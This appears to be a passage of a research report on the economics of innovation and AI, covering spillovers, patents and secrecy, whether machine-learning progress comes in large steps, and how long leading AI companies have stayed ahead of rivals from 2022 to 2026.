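Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and many economists think that large American companies have gained market power since the 1980s. They usually measure it by the markup, a product's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, and that profits rose from 1 to 8 percent of sales. Innovators may therefore keep more of the value of their inventions than they did in Nordhaus's period. But profits can also rise without any invention when companies face fewer competitors, and part of a markup pays for fixed costs such as software and research.

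Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, calculated how markups affect the reward for finding a cheaper way to make an existing product. The company saves money on everything it already makes. It can also sell more, but only by lowering its price, so the extra sales add almost nothing to its profit. Buyers benefit from the extra goods, which are worth more than they cost to make. For listed American companies in 2015, the total benefit was on average 14 or 26 percent larger than the innovator's gain, depending on the method used to estimate markups. The innovator would therefore keep roughly 80 to 90 percent of the benefit.

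Okumura's figure is far above Nordhaus's 7 percent because it describes an improvement that no other company has learned from, while Nordhaus's covers all productivity growth, whoever had the ideas and whoever used them. If both are roughly right, innovators keep little mainly because others learn from and copy them. A company that could prevent copying might then keep most of the benefit of a small improvement. Okumura's calculation does not cover new products or breakthroughs large enough to change prices throughout an industry.

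### How soon rivals find out

In the 1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their new products and processes. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Rivals took longer to build on what they learned. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the time between a piece of work and later citations of it. When one firm cited another's work, the most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time the second firm needed to do its own research and publish or patent it, so they are consistent with rivals learning of the work within a year.

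### What it costs to copy

A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a 1981 study in which he, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Both figures cover everything from applied research to setting up a factory and starting to sell. For the 14 products that nobody had yet copied, the researchers used the innovating firms' estimates.

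Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the original cost. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how that patents do not reveal, gained from years of making related products. Samuel Slater gave Moses Brown the same kind of know-how when he rebuilt Brown's spinning machines.

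Mansfield's averages can be combined to estimate a typical lag. Suppose an innovator takes three years to bring a product to market, and an imitator needs 70 percent of that, or about 25 months. An imitator that waits until the product is on sale will be 25 months behind. One that hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once will be only four months behind. The four-month figure is optimistic for the imitator, since one that starts early has no finished product to study.

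Patents often delayed imitators only briefly. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent overall, by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, and by 7 percent for electronics and machinery. They thought patents delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield, 1984) gives the spread for 33 products.

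| Increase in the cost of imitation due to a patent | Number of products |
|---|---|
| Under 10 percent | 13 |
| 10 to 19 percent | 10 |
| 20 to 49 percent | 4 |
| 50 to 99 percent | 0 |
| 100 percent or more | 6 |

A few patents were very strong barriers to copying, but most were weak. Mansfield also found that a few companies were less likely to dominate an industry if its products were cheap and easy to copy. He called the relationship surprisingly close, but his data were limited. The causation could also partly run the other way, because a dominant company can make its products harder to copy.

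Companies that spent more on research also adopted other companies' inventions sooner. Mansfield argued that a company does research partly to understand and respond to what its rivals have done. The rivals most likely to catch a leader are therefore those already working on the same problems. Less capable companies took much longer. It generally took over ten years for all the major American coal, steel, railway and brewing companies to start using an important new technique, even though its existence was no secret.

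### Secrecy and head starts

Companies can profit from inventions without relying on patents. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories belonging to American manufacturers in 1994. They asked managers what percentage of their recent innovations each method had effectively protected. For new products, secrecy and being first to market each scored just over 50 percent, and patents scored lowest of the main methods. Managers considered patents effective for more than half of new products only in drugs and medical equipment.

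Secrecy was the most effective way to protect new production processes. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart, but rarely sees inside the factory. AI companies' training methods are similarly hard for competitors to observe.

Secrecy had also become more important. Cohen and colleagues could match 33 industries in their 1994 survey with industries in a 1983 survey. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting new products in none of the 33 in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. The two surveys used different wording, which could explain part of the change. But secrecy also ranked near the top in a separate pilot survey in 1995, whose questions were more like those of 1983. When Cohen and colleagues asked why companies had chosen not to patent an invention, 24 percent said their main reason was that a patent discloses information.

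These scores reflect the number of innovations, not their value, so a company might protect only a tenth of its innovations with patents and still earn most of its profit from that tenth. Many companies also protected the same invention in several ways, keeping it secret during development and then relying on a patent or a head start. Those that relied on a head start tended to rely on their factories and sales staff as well. Being first is worth more to a company that can quickly make and sell a lot of the product.

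### Separating shared knowledge from lost business

When a company does more research, it gives other companies ideas but may also take their customers. A study that measured only the combined effect could find none even if both effects were large. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close companies are in their technology and, separately, in the products they sell.

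They measured how close each pair of companies was in technology by comparing the shares of their patents in each technical class, using the similarity formula that Juhász and colleagues used for manuals and patents. They measured closeness in products the same way, using each company's sales across industries. Two companies can be close on one measure but not the other. Makers of car sensors and medical sensors, for example, might hold similar patents but have no customers in common, while two drug companies might treat the same disease with different chemistry.

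For each company, the researchers then added up the accumulated research spending of all the others, giving more weight to those with similar technology. They calculated a second total the same way, but gave more weight to companies with similar products. If knowledge spreads, a company should become more productive as the first total grows. If rivals take its business, its market value should fall as the second total grows.

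A promising new technology could raise every company's research and market value at the same time, even if none learned from the others. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They concluded that the spread of knowledge outweighs the loss of business, and that research benefits society at least twice as much as it benefits the company that pays for it.

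In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 companies instead of 705. When companies with similar technology had 10 percent more accumulated research, a company's market value relative to its physical capital was about 3 percent higher and its productivity about 2 percent higher. When companies with similar products had 10 percent more, that ratio was just under 1 percent lower and productivity was unchanged. With the tax-based method, the estimated effect of similar-technology companies' research on market value was two thirds smaller, but its effect on productivity was no smaller.

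### Private and social returns

From these results, Lucking and colleagues estimated what one more dollar of accumulated research adds to output each year. The formulas are

private return = (*Y*/*G*)(*a* + *b*/2)

social return = (*Y*/*G*)(*a* + *s*).

*Y*/*G* is the typical company's output divided by its accumulated research, which is 2.345. The other three terms measure how strongly research raises the company's own productivity (*a* = 0.015), lowers its rivals' market value (*b* = 0.086) and raises the productivity of companies with similar technology (*s* = 0.231). The calculation halves *b*, on the assumption that half of the rivals' loss comes from lost output and half from lower prices. The private return is 13.6 percent and the social return is 57.7 percent.

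Of the 13.6 cents the company gains, 3.5 come from its own higher productivity and 10.1 from business taken from rivals. Society gains 57.7 cents, of which 54.2 come from other companies' higher productivity. This breakdown depends heavily on treating all companies as identical and on the very small value of *a*, which is lower than the original study's 0.043. The lower value also explains why the private return fell from the original study's 20.7 percent while the social return hardly changed.

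Economists had found similar gaps by adding up the costs and benefits of individual innovations. Mansfield and his co-workers did this for 17 innovations in the 1970s, and the US National Science Foundation then paid two consulting firms to do the same for 20 innovations each.

| Evidence | Private return | Social return | Social divided by private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 innovations, Mansfield | 25% | 56% | 2.2 |
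| 20 innovations, Nathan Associates | 36% | 70% | 1.9 |
| 20 innovations, Foster Associates | 24% | 99% | 4.1 |
| 705 companies, 1981 to 2001 | 20.7% | 55.0% | 2.7 |
| 1,985 companies, up to 2015 | 13.6% | 57.7% | 4.2 |

The first three rows are medians for whole innovations, and the last two are returns on an additional dollar of research. In all five, the innovator gets between about a quarter and a half of the social return. These shares are much higher than Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, partly because a rate of return includes normal profit, which he leaves out.

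A company would probably keep a larger share of the value of its inventions if it did most of the research in its field. Spillovers benefit other companies because each company in these samples does only a small part of the research. In a company that did half of it, teams could often build on each other's ideas. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies produce lower social returns because they tend to work in technical niches where few others can use their ideas.

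### Do inventors learn from their neighbours?

Knowledge may also spread unevenly between places. Patents are useful for studying this because they list earlier patents and give the inventors' addresses. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson tested whether inventors cite patents from their own area unusually often. Companies in the same industry tend to be in the same places, which could by itself produce many local citations. To account for this, the researchers paired each citing patent with another from the same technical class and about the same date that did not cite the earlier patent. The citing patents were more likely than their matches to come from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the patents they cited.

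Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that the technical classes were too broad. A single class can contain several technologies, each with its own centre, so the paired patent may belong to a different industry from the original. When they matched patents by narrower subclasses, inventors still favoured patents from their own country, but the preference for their own state and city disappeared. Jaffe and his colleagues replied that a narrower match is not necessarily better, and that the method discards many patents that have no close match.

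Thompson later avoided the matching problem by using the citations that patent examiners add. Examiners have little reason to know the inventor's neighbours, so their citations give a baseline for how local the relevant technology is. The inventors' own citations were more local than the examiners', even within the United States. Local learning is therefore probably real, though weaker than the 1993 comparison suggested. It would most help the competitors located closest to a leader, since they are the most likely to hire the leader's staff or have employees who meet them.

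### Has diffusion slowed?

Some economists think that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading companies to the rest. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others, using data from many OECD countries. After 2001, the leaders' productivity grew several times as fast as the others'.

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked for a single cause of several American trends since about 1980, including higher markups, more concentrated industries and fewer new firms. In their model, a company that has fallen behind can catch up through its own research or by learning from the leader. They found that slower learning from leaders fits the trends better than lower company taxes, larger research subsidies or higher costs of starting a business. The evidence is mostly indirect, because they infer the slower learning from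 the effects it would have.

The same trends could arise without any change in how fast knowledge spreads. Software is expensive to write but cheap to use in one more branch or factory, so it helps large companies most even if everyone understands it. Global markets and online shopping may also have moved sales towards companies that were already more efficient. Productivity is also usually measured from revenue, so a leading company can look more productive just because it raised its prices.

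Lucking and colleagues, who have more direct evidence, found no lasting slowdown. Companies benefited about as much from the research of others with similar technology in 2010 to 2015 as in the late 1980s. Measured by market value, this benefit was 48 percent larger between 1995 and 2004, probably because investors were so enthusiastic about technology companies. The effect of a company's own research on its market value was 37 percent lower in 2010 to 2015 than in the late 1980s. We would expect it to have risen if companies had become much better at keeping their discoveries to themselves.

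Both findings could be correct, because they concern different companies. Lucking and colleagues studied listed companies with patents, the ones best able to learn from each other. The OECD comparison includes many firms that do little or no research. Leaders may be pulling away from ordinary firms while their closest rivals keep up as well as before. But Lucking and colleagues used patents granted by 2006 to measure how similar companies' technologies were, so their method could miss a more recent change.

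### A new estimate of the innovator's share

Okumura's 2026 paper suggests that innovators keep even less of the return on research than Bloom and colleagues thought. The older method counts the output rivals lose as the innovator's gain, valued at its full selling price. But the innovator has to pay for workers and materials to make those goods, so it gains much less than their price. When Okumura applied the older method to a model of the 2015 American economy, the social return was 2.62 times the private return. With the corrected method and the same technology spillovers, it was 6.24 times, so the innovator's return would be only about 16 percent of society's. Since the spillovers come from Bloom and colleagues' 2013 study, the new ratio isn't independent evidence of how much knowledge spreads to other firms.

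Okumura also found that a small innovator's growth can make the economy less efficient. If a company with a markup of 1.1 hires workers from a dominant rival with a markup of 1.4, each dollar of wages produces goods worth $1.10 instead of $1.40. In the model, innovators with less than 5 percent of their market do about 40 percent of the research, and their growth lowers efficiency on average. Nearly all of their research is still worth more to society than it costs, because other companies learn from it. Without these spillovers, more than 90 percent of it would be worth less than it costs.

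## Whether progress in machine learning comes in a few large steps

Rivals usually learn how a new product or process works within about a year, but a single discovery could be so valuable that even a short head start puts its owner far ahead. The likelihood of this depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

A single large advance can put the company that finds it far ahead, but when advances are small, the company that benefits most is one that can use everybody's. Suppose ten equally good AI companies keep their discoveries secret, and all the discoveries together would make training a thousand times as efficient. If there are three tenfold advances and three different companies find them, each of those companies is ten times as efficient as the other seven. With 38 advances of 20 percent each, a typical company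 finds four and doubles its efficiency, and a lucky one that finds seven is only 1.7 times as efficient as the typical one. A company that could use all 38 would be about 500 times as efficient as the typical one.

### Hanson's citation test

In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson argued that progress in a few large steps would be the main reason to expect one AI project to jump ahead, but that studies of innovation give little reason to expect such progress. He wrote that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that this has been true of computer science so far. He accepts exceptions elsewhere, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

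Robin Hanson gave locomotives as an example in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that studies the future of AI. As he recalled the data, the best locomotive of its day improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. He thinks this is partly because a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote a similar finding for software. Katja Grace reviewed progress in computer chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems in 2013, and found that the gains tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

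One of Hanson's readers objected that small advances can add up to a sudden jump. Improvements in bomb design left the explosive yield at zero until, together, they raised it to 22 kilotons. The jump was sudden for outsiders, but a rival still had to make all the small improvements to match it.

Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually concentrated in a few large steps. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if it is, citations should be spread unusually unequally across the field's papers. He predicted that they would not be much more unequal than in most other fields.

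He relied on a striking regularity. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared fields as different as nuclear physics, mathematics and tropical medicine. An article with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the curves for all the fields nearly coincided. The common curve is a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the citations follows a bell curve. Its variance is about 1.3, so its standard deviation *σ* is 1.14. On such a curve, the most cited fraction *p* of papers receives a share

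Φ(*σ* + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*))

of all citations, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top 1 percent of papers therefore get about 12 percent of the citations, and the top 10 percent get about 44 percent.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked this regularity on a larger scale and found that many fields have similar curves but quite a few do not. Computer science may be one of the exceptions. According to *The skewness of computer science* (2009), the top 7 percent of its journal articles collected more than half of the citations, while the common curve implies about 37 percent. Part of the gap exists because the curve leaves out articles with few or no citations.

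Citations in computer science have since become more unequal. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured this inequality across 7.2 million papers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has them all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, then fell slightly. If citations follow a lognormal curve, the share going to the most-cited 1 percent of papers rose from about 13 to 19 percent. This counts somewhat against Hanson's prediction, but Lu and colleagues did not compare machine learning with other fields. They also think researchers have crowded into one approach, which would concentrate citations even if the advances were no larger than before.

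### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

Hanson noticed a possible flaw in his test. Citations might depend only on an advance's rank within its field, so the year's most important paper would get about the same share whether it was slightly better than the next one or a thousand times better. Every field would then have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness.

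The objection is stronger than he acknowledged. If nearly all fields have the same curve, either they are all about equally lumpy or citations are a poor measure of lumpiness, and citation data alone cannot show which is true.

Hanson suggested that the value of patents might be better evidence than citations. In 2000, the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. In each set, the most valuable tenth produced between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns. The top tenth of papers receive 44 percent of citations, which is below even the lowest of these figures, so citations probably understate how much the value of advances varies.

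This makes Hanson's statement that most value lies in small innovations doubtful, at least for inventions that someone patents or sells. It is less of a problem for his conclusion about AI, because the top tenth of 1,000 patents is still 100 patents, usually with many owners. For one team to jump ahead, value would have to be much more concentrated, with a single advance worth more than most of the others combined.

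### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it was better than any human. It also had a simpler design, with one neural network instead of two.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, and no laboratory to get far ahead. Yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had improved. In about two years, computers had gone from being unable to challenge a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky supposed that if nobody else could build such a program, it was because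 of either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise.

Hanson replied that one unusually large terrorist attack or earthquake should not much change estimates of how large such events usually are. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In the 2019 interview, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

The earthquake comparison works because seismologists have records of thousands of earthquakes. There are far fewer comparable advances in AI, so each one should count for more as evidence. If an advance of this size has a 50 percent chance of happening within a decade when progress is lumpy and a 10 percent chance when it is smooth, seeing one should raise the odds of lumpy progress fivefold. Hanson's point that Go is a narrow task is more convincing, since AlphaGo Zero gave its owner no advantage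 outside a few games.

Kokotajlo later suggested a candidate for the second lump in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He observed that much of the argument also fits GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. They beat many specialised programs with a great deal of computing power and a simple standard design, though OpenAI did not invent that design. These models are much more general than a Go program, so they are better evidence against Hanson's view of intelligence as many separate skills.

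### How much came from each advance

Researchers can measure whether progress comes in a few large steps by testing how much less computing power each new method needs to reach the same performance. Using data on 231 models from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), researchers estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but they did not establish which methods were responsible.

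In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether progress comes in a few large steps by training small language models and removing one improvement at a time. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7 times.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that one advance, the transformer, became more valuable with scale. Almost all current language models use this design. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

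This happens if the transformer's errors fall faster as compute grows. Let *C* be the compute that the older design uses, and suppose that the avoidable part of its error falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−*a*</sup>, while the new design's falls with the larger exponent *b*. Setting the two errors equal shows that the new design's advantage grows in proportion to

*C*<sup>1 − *a*/*b*</sup>.

If *a*/*b* is 0.8, for example, a hundred times as much compute makes the advantage 2.5 times as large.

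A second advance that mattered more at large scale was a better balance between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this choice in 2020, but it gave model sizes that were too large. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the largest training runs of 2023. Because efficiency gains multiply, the table uses logarithms to divide up the total.

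| Advance | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100 percent |

Progress was very lumpy on these figures, but they depend on a huge extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the study for using experiments of at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations to draw conclusions about training runs up to 100,000 times as large. The result is also sensitive to details, since an earlier version of the paper implied a total gain of over 20,000-fold at a somewhat larger scale. The current version's total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate it was meant to explain. Better training text, which the experiments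 did not test, could account for some of the difference.

### Many small advances since the transformer

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of both training text and model design. They combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with collections of text from the same years and trained small models on each combination. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest advance, the transformer itself. The gain from text came from wider collection and better filtering, and no single step was comparable to the transformer.

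Progress looks similar in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach found that the great majority of records in the contest's medium-sized category beat the previous one by a modest factor, and estimated that methods at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year. Contestants publish their methods and build on each other's, so the contest is a small example of progress that depends on everybody's ideas.

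Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that leading companies often find ways to make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes twice as efficient and occasionally ten times. He guessed that together these improvements made training about four times as efficient each year. Byrnes doubts this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He puts the total gain from better learning methods since 2018 at perhaps tenfold, and suspects that Amodei also counts work that merely keeps larger groups of chips running efficiently. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, while Amodei can see his company's unpublished results. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain is closer to Byrnes's figure, but their models may be too small to benefit from some of the improvements.

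Byrnes concludes that if researchers get most of the available efficiency soon after the main idea, a big idea can be useful without a long series of small ones. Hanson would reject this conclusion. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually and thinks it could improve very suddenly, though he admits that one case is weak evidence for this.

All these measurements concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Patel and Han note that many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Nobody has a comparable breakdown for reinforcement learning.

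### A large advance can pay off slowly

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. If a company had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then changed only the size of its models, it would have seemed to make new discoveries every year, because its efficiency would have kept rising relative to an LSTM while staying the same relative to an earlier transformer. Some of the smooth progress in earlier estimates may therefore be the delayed effect of a single invention.

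*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms increase an AI's abilities only if there is enough compute to use them. In that case, a company that automated its research might find an excellent method but need more chips to get the full benefit, and the wait would give rivals longer to find out about the method.

But scale also helps the largest companies. The best methods may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a company with little compute could miss them. Byrnes suggests that the mistake about model size lasted until 2022 partly because it did little harm in smaller training runs, and partly because finding it required training many large models.

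### Who invented the large advances, and who used them

The inventors of the best-known large advances published them, and other organisations were using them within about a year.

| Advance | Inventor | Made public | Early use elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, which made neural networks the standard for recognising images | University of Toronto | Autumn 2012 | Leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest | about 1 year |
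| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 | 12 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 7 months |
| Better balance of model size and text | DeepMind | March 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |

Facebook's free Go program, ELF OpenGo, beat several of the world's top 30 players. So once DeepMind had explained how to build such a program, another company could do it without Google's special chips.

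Google patented the transformer in 2019, but rivals kept using it. All eight of its inventors later left the company. By late 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT was the most famous product based on the transformer.

Keeping the transformer secret could have put rivals years behind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017. The compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a rival without the transformer would have needed about three years of growth to make up the difference. By 2023 the disadvantage would have been 352-fold, or more than four years of growth. By the same calculation, a rival would need about six months of growth to make up for a twofold gain in efficiency and about seven weeks for a 1.2-fold gain.

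Google might not have been able to keep the secret that long. In 2014, researchers had already published the transformer's main component, a technique called attention, and others were working on the same problems. Even a rival that knew only that a much better design existed would have had a strong reason to look for it, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

Companies keep some useful methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period. Differences between companies were larger. Microsoft, the most efficient, needed about one-sixtieth of the compute that a typical small developer used to reach the same test score. But Microsoft is known for training small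 models on text written by other AI models, so part of its advantage may come from those other models.

Such methods had little effect on who had the best model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold. A company with the most compute can stay ahead even if everyone knows its methods. But a large advance in methods gives its inventor a lasting lead only if the inventor keeps it secret and nobody else finds it. AI companies now publish less than Google did in 2017. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design in 2023 or explain in detail how it trained its first reasoning models in 2024, but rivals soon had reasoning models of their own.

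## How long leading AI companies have stayed ahead, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic released their own chatbots the following March. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model, that month, and no other company matched it for almost a year. Most leads since then have been shorter, though their exact length depends on how you measure them.

### Who was first

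The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model of ability *C* gets a fraction

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

of a test right, where *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates all these numbers together. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

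The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models released up to mid-August 2026. It shows the time between each of eight record-setting models and the first model from another company to score at least as high. It does the same for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Record | Score | Next company to match it | Months | First open-weight model to match it | Months |
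|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | 126.2 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), May 2024 | 128.8 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2.3 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI), September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek, R1 | 4.3 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.3 |
| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | 142.7 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 7.2 |
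| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | 147.1 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | 150.0 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 153.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 2026 | 161.7 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | none by mid-August | – |

The median lag is 3.4 months for the next company and 8 months for open-weight models. OpenAI had the highest score on 82 percent of the days between GPT-4's release and mid-August 2026, Anthropic on 15 percent and Google on 3 percent. OpenAI was first most of the time, but its rivals were rarely more than a few months behind.

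Small differences in score can change these lags a lot. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.15 points of o3 in less than three months. The table still shows a lag of seven months, which ends when Gemini 3 Pro clearly passed o3. Epoch's margin of error is usually one to three points either way, so xAI may have caught up in July 2025.

Particular abilities have spread at a similar speed. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI and the Chinese company ByteDance released their own in January 2025, and ByteDance published the weights. In February 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Code, which writes and runs software from a command line, and OpenAI released a rival product in April.

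All the record-setting models came from American companies. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### How a gap in score becomes months

The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each point of a lead equals about 0.86 months of progress at that rate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record of 169, which is a lead of about four months.

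But the lead lasted only days, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied it. The calculation gives the time the record would normally have taken to rise by five points, but a rival working in parallel may already have an unreleased model that achieves most of that gain.

Epoch also revises old scores as it adds new test results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, but by November Epoch had revised it to 169. Fable 5.2's lead would have been worth almost seven months if measured against the original 166.

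The pace of progress affects how much time a lead represents. Models that answer without first reasoning at length improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a five-point lead equals ten months of progress. According to Epoch AI, the top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. If progress doubles in speed and a rival stays four months behind, the gap in ability also doubles.

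Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also depend on the method, ranging from four to seven months. Epoch AI found that the best open models were 8 points behind the best closed ones, on average, between January and May 2026. Dividing that gap by the trend gives about seven months. Epoch instead measures, for each day, how long ago the best closed model was last no better than the best open one, which gives six months. It prefers a more lenient version that gives four months, in which an open model has caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. The lenient version gave three months in October 2025, so the gap seems to have widened slightly.

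*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 days |
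| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These are the lags on the day of release, when an open-weight model is most competitive. By 3 December 2026, 29 days had passed without a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. Kimi was still about three months ahead of Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

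The choice of tests can double or triple the measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index but almost seven months behind on Epoch's index. Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4o on Epoch's scores ten weeks after GPT-4o's release. On four tests that SemiAnalysis used, no open model came close to GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

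The evaluation group METR uses a measure closer to practical work. It estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In November 2025, METR estimated that length at just under an hour for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2 Thinking was less than seven months behind.

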